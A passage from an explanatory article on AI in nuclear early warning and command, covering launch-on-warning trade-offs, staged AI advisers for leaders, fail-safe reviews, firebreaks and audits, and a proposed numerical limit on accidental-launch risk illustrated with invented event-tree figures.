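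Waiting to launch is a problem mainly for states whose weapons an attacker might destroy first. Supporters of launch on warning argue that a promise to wait might tempt an enemy to strike. To wait safely, these states would need less vulnerable forces and a leadership that could survive an attack, which would be much slower and more expensive to achieve than redesigning a screen.

More time also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Staff had years to notice that the building in Minab had become a school. Waiting removes a good excuse for merely confirming a machine's conclusion, but the other measures would still be needed to make sure somebody assesses the evidence.

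### Support that could strengthen human judgement

A check that uses more AI can sometimes be better than one that uses less. Lin sees opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting which equipment will need maintenance, provided that human judgement remains central to critical decisions. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, goes further in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting. He argues that AI could speed up warning by combining live sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence about an enemy's readiness. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm would probably be modest compared with that of today's semi-automated process.

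Long gives no data for that estimate, and the suggestion about readiness calls for caution. If software combines intelligence and sensor data into one score, a tense week could raise the score even if the sensor data doesn't change. A display that showed the two separately would let an officer use both.

Long also describes stages by which the paper binder of options that an American president uses now could become an AI adviser. The same pages could first appear on a tablet, and links to databases could then be added. Next, the tablet might predict what the president wanted to know, and finally it might recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step probably adds risk. The first two mostly help the president reach evidence faster. From the third step onwards, the software also influences which evidence the president sees, so a government should demand much stronger testing from that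 point.

AI might be particularly useful for finding reasons to doubt an alarm. Pogrebna and Paul suggest that well-designed tools could disrupt bias by raising alternatives and making people state their assumptions. In a warning centre, software could list what officers should see if the attack were real and point out what is missing. A mistake by such a tool would usually lead to a needless check. A mistake that led officers to dismiss a real warning could do more harm, so they would need to check for themselves that the evidence was missing.

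### Reviews, frameworks and a numerical limit

Someone outside the warning centre would have to make sure that these measures exist and keep working. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions.

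A review could reveal things that no single office knows, such as whether two supposedly separate warnings rely on the same model. But a periodic review examines a system at one moment, and the software may change many times before the next review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks" to deal with part of this problem. Under this proposal, a military that introduced a tool for maintenance or sorting images would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation before moving it into a more sensitive role.

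The Federation's memo on risk assessment proposes that five American defence and nuclear offices write a common framework covering false AI outputs, human reliance on AI and security against attack. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Both offices have the knowledge, but STRATCOM would be judging tools it wants to use, which is a good reason to add outside reviewers. The Arms Control Association calls for independent audits and for regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations.

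Saltini and Pan would judge the whole system by its results instead of prescribing a human role. They borrow the approach from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and left engineers some freedom in how to achieve it. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

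Analysts would check whether a system meets the limit by drawing an event tree and multiplying the probabilities of each step towards an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that false threat data appear once in ten years, automatic cross-checks miss 1% of them, officers approve 5% of the false alarms that get through, and a leader would launch on 1% of approved alarms. The risk is then 1 in 2 million a year, five times the limit. If officers instead copy the machine 80% of the time and judge the remaining cases as before, they approve 81% of the false alarms, and the risk rises to about 1 in 120,000 a year. This is why a promise to keep a human in the loop is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has measured how many false alarms the human catches.

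One objection is that nobody could establish such a small number. Planted tests could give the figure for officers, at least under test conditions, but no test can show how often a president would launch on a false alarm. Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational factors are hard to quantify, and would keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. They also accept that governments may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence, or too high even at its lowest achievable level. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show those governments that promising human control is not enough.
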